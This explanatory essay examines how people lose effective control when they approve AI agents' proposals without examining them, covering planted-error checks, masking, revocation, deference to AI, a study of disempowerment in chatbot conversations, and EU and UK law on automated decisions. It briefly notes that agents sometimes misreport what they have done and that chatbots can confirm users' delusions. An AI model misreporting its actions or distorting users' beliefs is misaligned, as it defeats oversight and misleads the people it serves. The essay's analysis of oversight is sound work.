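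Larger approvals might get more attention, as the 39% rejection rate for plans suggests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists reviewing plans and flagging irreversible actions among the alternatives to simple approval. But each approval then covers more, so one careless click could commit the manager to the whole event. Plausible plans seemed to mislead people in the study by He and colleagues. The manager would do better to approve the plan and then, separately, the deposit. A spending cap would protect her even when her attention lapses. In more than half of the answers that Wu and colleagues received about granting agents more autonomy, respondents asked for safeguards of this general kind, which make agents bounded, observable or reversible.

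### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another remedy, called *cognitive forcing*, is to make people think before they can accept an AI's answer, for example by having them decide for themselves first. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues found that it reduced over-reliance on AI, but *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that people rated it less useful than designs that let them act quickly.

Answering before hearing advice doesn't protect people from bad advice if they can't tell who is right. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, all participants gave an answer and a confidence rating before they spoke to the advisor. Without feedback, the AI that was always wrong still persuaded them almost half of the time. The experiments didn't include people who gave no first answer, so answering first may have helped somewhat.

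If the user makes her own decision before looking at the agent's proposal, she also loses much of what she hoped to gain from an agent. In the earlier illustration, deciding alone took $5 worth of her time, and she would now spend that on every decision. If she did this for only one proposal in ten, the average cost would be 50 cents per proposal, and she would still stay in practice and see how often she and the agent disagree.

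Cognitive forcing can also focus on the agent's plan. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared an exercise about a plan's assumptions with one based on what-if questions. For the team event, the assumptions exercise might show the manager that the agent had assumed the event needed a conference room. She could then reject that requirement without first choosing a hotel herself.

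### Planted errors and feedback

The checking model suggests that planted errors could keep the manager checking proposals, as well as measure her catch rate. Suppose every twentieth proposal is a planted error that the software would never carry out, and the software tells her afterwards whether she caught it. If this always restores her checking probability to 1, she checks an average of 76% of 200 proposals, compared with 17% without planted errors.

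It is optimistic to assume that one reminder fully restores her attention, but there is some evidence that feedback helps. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for right answers and told them after each question whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they got from the chatbot, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they hadn't just become more suspicious. Because the researchers introduced pay and feedback together, we can't tell how much each contributed. Planted errors would also provide feedback only occasionally, rather than after every question.

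Even with pay and feedback, the chatbot's mistakes lowered participants' accuracy. They answered 45.5% of questions correctly when it was wrong, compared with 64.2% when they had no chatbot.

Planted errors also take up the manager's time. She would make about 152 checks over 200 proposals instead of 33. At $4 per check, she would spend about $475 more to catch about one more genuine error. That could be worthwhile for large deposits but not for lunch orders. The method would work less well if the software didn't alert her when she missed a planted error, because she would think the proposal had been fine.

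### Judging the agent by its uncorrected output

An agent's results can be a misleading guide to whether it still needs review if someone has corrected its work first. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) calls this problem "masking". In the paper's example, the agent is right about 67% of the time and a reviewer catches 70% of its errors, so the final results are right 90% of the time and the agent looks 35% more competent than it is. If a company removes the reviewer because the results are good, accuracy falls back to 67%.

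Azevedo's solution is to base decisions about autonomy on the agent's uncorrected output. The evidence for this comes from theory and simulations, but the arithmetic applies to any reviewed work. Counting the reviewer's corrections isn't enough, because she can't count the errors she misses. Suppose that, over time, she goes from catching 70% of errors to catching 20%, while the agent stays the same:

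| Per 100 proposals | Reviewer catches 70% | Reviewer catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's proposals that are right | 67 | 67 |
| Corrections she makes | 23 | 7 |
| Agent's success rate, judging by her corrections | 77% | 93% |
| Final results that are right | 90 | 73 |

As she checks less carefully, she makes fewer corrections, so the agent seems to improve while the final results get worse. She might take the drop in corrections as a reason to check even less.

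The company can avoid this by saving the agent's original proposals and having someone else examine a random sample closely. With 50 proposals, the estimate would typically be within about 13 percentage points of the truth, close enough to distinguish 67% from 93%. The company would need a much larger sample for an agent that is wrong only 1% of the time, because there is a 61% chance that 50 proposals contain no errors. For the team event, the best person to examine the sample may be a colleague who has never used the agent and still phones hotels.

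## When deference hands control to the system

Suppose a colleague who still phones hotels looks through the agent's last fifty bookings and finds that five of them were poor. The office manager approved all fifty. She had the right to refuse each one, so in one sense she made every decision. The argument that she had nevertheless lost control goes like this:

1. A person controls an outcome only if she can notice and change an outcome that she would reject.
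2. When she repeatedly accepts a system's choices without examining them, she loses that ability.
3. The system's choices then settle the outcome.
4. Control therefore passes to the system, although she keeps the veto.

The argument concerns unexamined acceptance, so it doesn't apply to a manager who reads every proposal and agrees with it. The first premise repeats the definition of effective control, and anyone who prefers another definition can reject it. The second premise is a claim about how people behave, so evidence could refute it. The last step holds only if the system gains control when the manager loses it.

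### Setting limits instead of checking

A company director never sees most of the decisions her staff make, but we wouldn't usually say she has lost control of the company. She chose the staff, set their budgets and can dismiss them. Perhaps the manager controls her agent in the same way, even if she never looks at the hotels it picks.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* defends a version of this view. In its main example, the head of a research group has an agent handle her professional correspondence. The agent sorts messages, drafts replies, schedules meetings and declines minor requests, getting through dozens of items an hour. If she approved each action, the agent would save her very little time. So she sets rules, priorities and conditions under which the agent must ask her before it starts work. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the rules. People find monitoring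 the hardest part of supervision to keep up, so the paper moves most of the supervisor's effort to before and after the agent acts.

The paper relies on the idea of *tracking*. A system tracks a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. Tracking is close to the counterfactual test for effective control, and it doesn't require anyone to look at individual actions. For example, an agent that obeys the manager's rule about step-free access meets this test. The first premise is therefore too narrow if it means the manager must notice problems at the moment of approval. She can also prevent them beforehand or correct them later.

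But some reasons are much easier to turn into rules than others. The paper describes a self-driving car that responds perfectly to every junction and pedestrian but ignores the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. The manager's agent could obey every rule about access and price but miss the point of the event, which is to help two recently merged departments get to know each other. Small decisions can also add up to something she would reject. An agent that declines minor requests might have a good reason each time and still turn away every student for six months. To catch this, she would have to check the log for patterns as well as individual mistakes.

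### What revocation requires

Dismissing the agent does not undo bookings it has already made. The threat of dismissal is also a weak safeguard unless the manager has a workable alternative and can find out that the agent is failing.

Suppose the agent makes one booking a week and one in ten is bad. The manager hears about only one in five of the bad bookings, and she will dismiss the agent after hearing about three. On average this takes 150 bookings, or almost three years, with 15 of them bad. If someone audited every booking, she would dismiss the agent after about 30. The evidence also has to come from a source other than the agent, since agents sometimes misreport what they have done.

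How well the right to revoke protects a user depends just as much on her alternative to the agent. In the earlier illustration, a decision was worth $75 if the user made it alone and $78 if she delegated it. If the agent became more than $3 worse, she would do better to take the decision back. Suppose that after two years without practice, her own decisions are worth only $60. The agent can now get $18 worse before she has reason to dismiss it, so the same right protects her much less. She could restore some of that protection by keeping a second agent available, or a colleague who knows how to do the job.

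Revocation also gives only coarse control. Chin and colleagues argue that control requires "requisite variety", meaning enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way of one's goals. An on/off switch offers very little variety. If the agent books excellent hotels but always overspends slightly on dinner, the manager will sensibly keep it, and she will go on overpaying unless she can also adjust its instructions.

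### Deferring to a reliable source

If the agent is a better judge than the manager, the manager might make the results worse by examining its proposals. Philosophers have long debated how far people should defer to human experts. Some, including Linda Zagzebski, argue that a reliable authority's judgement should replace one's own reasons (*preemptionism*). Others argue that one should give the expert's judgement a lot of weight but add it to the reasons one already has (the *total evidence* view). *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies this debate to AI systems that outperform people in a particular field.

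The case for replacing one's own judgment with an authority's rests on the authority's track record. Suppose a clerk and an AI each decide whether to pay or hold an invoice. The AI is right 90% of the time and the clerk 70%, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 34 invoices in every 100, and the AI is right about 27 of those. If the clerk overrides the AI in a random quarter of the disagreements, accuracy falls from 90% to 85%, so she would do better to ignore her own opinion.

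But suppose she overrides the AI on five invoices in every 100, each time because she has information the AI lacks, such as that the chairs never arrived. If she is right about four of the five, accuracy rises to 93%. The two views differ in practice only when she has such information, because both would otherwise have her follow the AI.

Lange accepts much of the appeal of preemptionism but thinks that three familiar objections to it become more serious with AI:

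- An authority can overlook something the user knows. A system with an impressive record may lead her to assume that it has already taken this into account.
- People who trust a bad authority can lose the means of finding out that it is bad. An AI may give fewer warning signs than a person, such as hesitation or self-doubt.
- A user may give up her own reasons and get none in return, like a doctor who accepts a diagnosis without knowing which features of the scan produced it.

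The last two objections apply more to an image classifier than to a language model, which can usually give reasons when asked. But those reasons may be wrong or incomplete, and a fluent explanation can make a bad answer more convincing. Lange exaggerates when he says that AI will always appear unquestionably superior, because people sometimes avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes.

His own rule is to defer by default, but to withhold or reconsider deference in four situations. The question may lie outside the field in which the system has been validated, as when the manager asks about staff morale. The system may show signs of bias or recurring errors, such as a third hotel with hidden fees. A comparably reliable source may disagree, as when an experienced travel agent gives a warning. Or the user may know something the system probably didn't consider, such as that a new colleague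 uses a wheelchair.

She has to notice each of these before the rule can help her. If she approves bookings without opening them, she won't find out that the agent overlooked the wheelchair. So even a rule of deferring most of the time depends on some of the ability that, according to the second premise, she loses.

It can also be rational to give up control. An airline passenger who can't fly is much safer leaving the plane to the pilot, but this doesn't give her control of it. Likewise, the manager's good reason to trust her agent doesn't refute the argument, though it may mean she shouldn't mind the conclusion.

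The case for deference is strongest where a track record exists. Lange writes about knowledge, such as whether a scan shows cancer. An agent can build a record of predicting room rates correctly. It is harder to show that the agent knows what the manager likes, because the only standard is her own judgement, which she may have stopped exercising.

### Has she lost the ability or stopped using it?

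Someone who has approved bookings unread for a year could start reading them tomorrow. On this view, she still has the ability to notice bad hotels but has stopped using it. Having that ability makes no difference to the fifty bookings she has already approved, because she wouldn't have noticed a bad one among them. But if she can resume checking whenever she likes, her loss of control is temporary, which matters a great deal for the next fifty.

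The second premise therefore contains two claims. One is that people who approve without looking don't catch bad proposals, which is close to a truism. The other is that doing so repeatedly makes it harder to start looking again. This is plausible for skills that fade without practice, but the evidence is thin. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, write that systematic research on how repeated delegation to language models affects people's capacity for independent deliberation is almost entirely absent. (They use "delegation" for acting on an AI's output with little checking, which here would usually be unexamined adoption.)

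They also warn against assuming that such behaviour is already widespread. Most of the studies they cite measure willingness to use AI or self-reported use, not what people do when a decision matters. We can therefore be much more confident that people give up control over a particular decision when they approve it without examining it than that doing so gradually destroys their ability to take control back.

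### When the user wants to defer

The manager might not care about hotels. Perhaps, after careful thought, she would say she'd rather spend the time with her children. If so, letting the agent choose the hotel carries out her judgement about how to spend her time, which matters more to her than the hotel.

This seems right, but it only shows that she controls how she spends her evenings. The agent still decides where the team will stay, and her endorsement doesn't make that decision follow her judgement. Her endorsement does give the agent permission to decide, and it may make the arrangement reasonable, especially if she would be content with any hotel the agent is likely to pick.

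The system may also have helped to produce the endorsement. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, borrows a distinction from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. A person *opts* when she confronts a life-changing choice as her own, and *drifts* when she ends up in a future through inertia or procedure. An AI might rank careers for a student and estimate her chances in each. She picks the top one, applies and is pleased with her decision. Ji worries that the system may have made one future look realistic and the others barely worth considering, so that she drifted while appearing to choose. She may still love the career she drifted into, and choosing one deliberately wouldn't have guaranteed her happiness.

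This is hard to test, because almost any contented person might have drifted. One check is to ask whether the person would still endorse the arrangement after seeing the options the system left out and a fair sample of its mistakes. If a manager is happy to let the agent choose because she thinks it never makes mistakes, her endorsement is based on a false belief. If she knows that one booking in ten is poor and still prefers a free evening, her endorsement is much more convincing. Ji is writing about choices that can change a person's values and can't easily be undone, so demanding the same reflection before every hotel booking would be excessive.

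### Where the control goes

Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control without an AI gaining any. If an agent books a room at a hotel that has closed because it read an outdated web page, the manager hasn't got what she wanted, and neither has anyone else. The fourth step should therefore be limited to the claim that the system's choices determine the outcome. Control may have gone to the company that configured the system, or to nobody.

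Control can also build up across many users without any one of them seeing it. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn that if many people consult similar systems, their decisions will become more alike. They cite 2021 work by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, which showed that reliance on one algorithm can leave society worse off even if it makes each decision-maker more accurate. Suppose ten thousand managers accept the first hotel that the same agent suggests. Each gives up very little, but whoever sets the agent's ranking can influence which hotels survive. A manager wouldn't discover this by checking her own bookings.

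This isn't inevitable, because people ask different questions, vendors compete, and an agent that adapts to its users may recommend a wider range of hotels than a popular guidebook would.

### Deference without disempowerment

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) explicitly separates deference from disempowerment. It defines a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Someone can defer without any of these happening, as when a child defers to a sensible parent. Because the definition concerns what happens to a person rather than what she is capable of, someone who lacks effective control but gets what she would have chosen anyway isn't disempowered in this sense.

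The researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, applied this framework to 1.5 million conversations on the company's Claude.ai service from one week in December 2025. A small model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Because a person's real values are seldom clear from a transcript, they mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. For example, a chatbot confirming a user's delusion about a government plot would count as severe potential for distorted beliefs.

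| Measure | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs, all topics | 0.076% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, healthcare and wellness | about 5% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, software development | under 1% |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs, all topics | 0.048% |
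| Signs that a user had taken actions at odds with their values, all topics | 0.018% |

The first two figures are not directly comparable, because the 8% includes moderate cases and covers potential for all three kinds of distortion. Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer than for distorted beliefs, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000.

In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of positive ratings than average. So did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. But ratings were well below average when there were signs, often expressions of regret, that users had acted against their values. Satisfaction is therefore a poor test of whether someone has lost control, presumably because people complain only about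 harms they have noticed.

The ratings don't establish that users prefer disempowering answers, since each rating covered a whole conversation and nobody saw the alternative. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts which answers people will like and is used to help train chatbots. They used it to choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers. This didn't change the share of disempowering answers much.

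All of these rates are quite uncertain. Over 95% of the classifier's ratings came within one level of a human's, but one level is the difference between a mild case and a moderate one. Rare events are also easy to overcount. If the classifier wrongly labelled one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, these errors would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The rates could also be too low, because the filter missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations and many people who regret following advice never return to tell the chatbot.

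Even with more accurate classification, a transcript in which a man asks what to text his girlfriend and replies "perfect" wouldn't show whether he sent the text, what he would have written himself, or whether he asks for help every day. Sharma and colleagues looked at single conversations, so they couldn't track anyone's deference over months. They also studied a consumer chatbot, and an agent that books and pays by itself may leave even fewer signs of what its user would have preferred.

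### Legal tests of whether a human decided

Courts and legislators face a similar question when an organisation says a person made a decision, but that person followed a computer's recommendation. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on explicit consent.

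In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice considered how much human involvement takes a decision outside this rule. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it described its methods in broad terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to lend.

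Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog about constitutional law, pointed out that the CJEU's answer depended on the German court's factual finding that when a score was too low, the bank refused the loan in almost all cases. The CJEU also feared a gap in protection, because if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant couldn't demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank generally wouldn't have one to give.

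Neither "draws strongly" nor an approval rate can distinguish careful loan officers from careless ones, which limits both as tests of effective control. The bank may also have more control than its officers, since it can change the cut-off or stop buying scores. But the CJEU was deciding how to protect the applicant, who needs an explanation from whoever can give one, however careful the loan officer was.

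Under EU guidance on Article 22, an organisation can't avoid the rule by inventing human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatic profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. For the review to be more than a token gesture, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. This test comes close to effective control, but to apply it a regulator would need to know what the reviewer does with bad recommendations, and can't learn that from the reviewer's job title.

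Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, override their output and stop them. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically. Awareness of the risk didn't seem to be enough for the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

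The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The provisions, which came into force in February 2026, also relaxed the earlier restriction on such decisions. Organisations can now usually make significant decisions by computer alone if they provide safeguards such as a right to human intervention, but stricter rules remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The European Commission proposed amending Article 22 in November 2025, so the EU's wording may change too.

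| Test | What it mainly looks at |
|---|---|
| SCHUFA ruling | How strongly the final decision follows the score |
| EU guidance on Article 22 | Whether a competent reviewer has real influence |
| Article 14 of the AI Act | Whether the system's design makes oversight possible |
| UK Act of 2025 | Whether human involvement is meaningful |

The tests based on data protection law protect the person a decision is about, such as a loan applicant, not the user who makes it, so they would rarely apply to the manager's hotel bookings. They are more useful to her as a checklist: a pattern of agreement, a reviewer with real influence, and a system she can override.

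### Four cases

A driver follows every instruction from her satellite navigation and no longer knows her way around her own city. She has lost a skill, so the second premise holds, but she still chooses the destination and will notice if she doesn't get there. If the system fails, she can use road signs or another app. Sharma and colleagues similarly don't regard people who use GPS and can't navigate by the stars as disempowered. The driver has less control over the route, because she probably wouldn't notice if it were five minutes slower. That seldom matters, but it does if the system sends her over an icy mountain pass to save five minutes and she no longer knows the safer road.

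An investor lets a professional manage her savings and can end the arrangement at a month's notice. She forbids tobacco shares and limits the share of risky investments. If an independent bank holds the assets and reports on them, she can easily find out whether the manager has broken these rules. Poor judgement is much harder to detect. Suppose the fund earns on average one percentage point a year less than a cheap index fund, and the yearly gap has a standard deviation of five points. The average shortfall would take about 100 years to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. Her right to withdraw therefore gives her good control over the limits she has set, but very little over the manager's skill.

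The arithmetic would be the same if the manager were an AI agent. However, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno argue that people who delegate to human professionals can usually contest the advice and hold someone accountable, while those who rely on a language model may not be able to do either. That depends on the contract, since an investment firm that uses an AI could still accept responsibility for the AI's decisions.

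**Scripted messages.** A man asks a chatbot what to write to his girlfriend, sends its answer word for word, then returns with her reply and asks again. He reads every message before sending it and could change any of them, so he has more opportunity for control than the driver or the investor. But he may be giving up something more important, because his girlfriend wants to know what he thinks, and no track record can make a chatbot an authority on that. Sharma and colleagues found about fifty cases in which users sent messages that an AI had drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives. Many regretted it at once, and some said "it wasn't me".

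Those users could recognise a message they would reject, but only after sending it. People also regret messages they wrote themselves, and the study doesn't compare the two kinds of message. For someone who struggles to write in a second language, a chatbot's draft may say what he means better than he could. Before he sends it, it would help to ask him what he wants the recipient to understand, and then whether the draft says that.

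A caseworker deciding applications for a welfare benefit has accepted all 400 of a system's recommendations. They might all have been right, but suppose an audit finds that eight were wrong. If she usually caught half of the errors, the chance of her missing all eight would be about 0.4%. The audit is therefore strong evidence that she catches far fewer than half, though it doesn't show why. She may be careless, have only five minutes per case, or lack the documents she would need to spot an error.

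Under the EU guidance, her decisions would probably count as solely automated on these facts, and the UK test would probably give the same result. The system's recommendations also seem to have the decisive role that the CJEU found in SCHUFA's scores. Telling her to pay more attention would do little if she has no time or can't see the evidence. Unlike the manager who would rather have a free evening, she can't justify deferring by saying that she is happy to, because a wrong refusal harms the applicants, who didn't choose the system and can't dismiss it.
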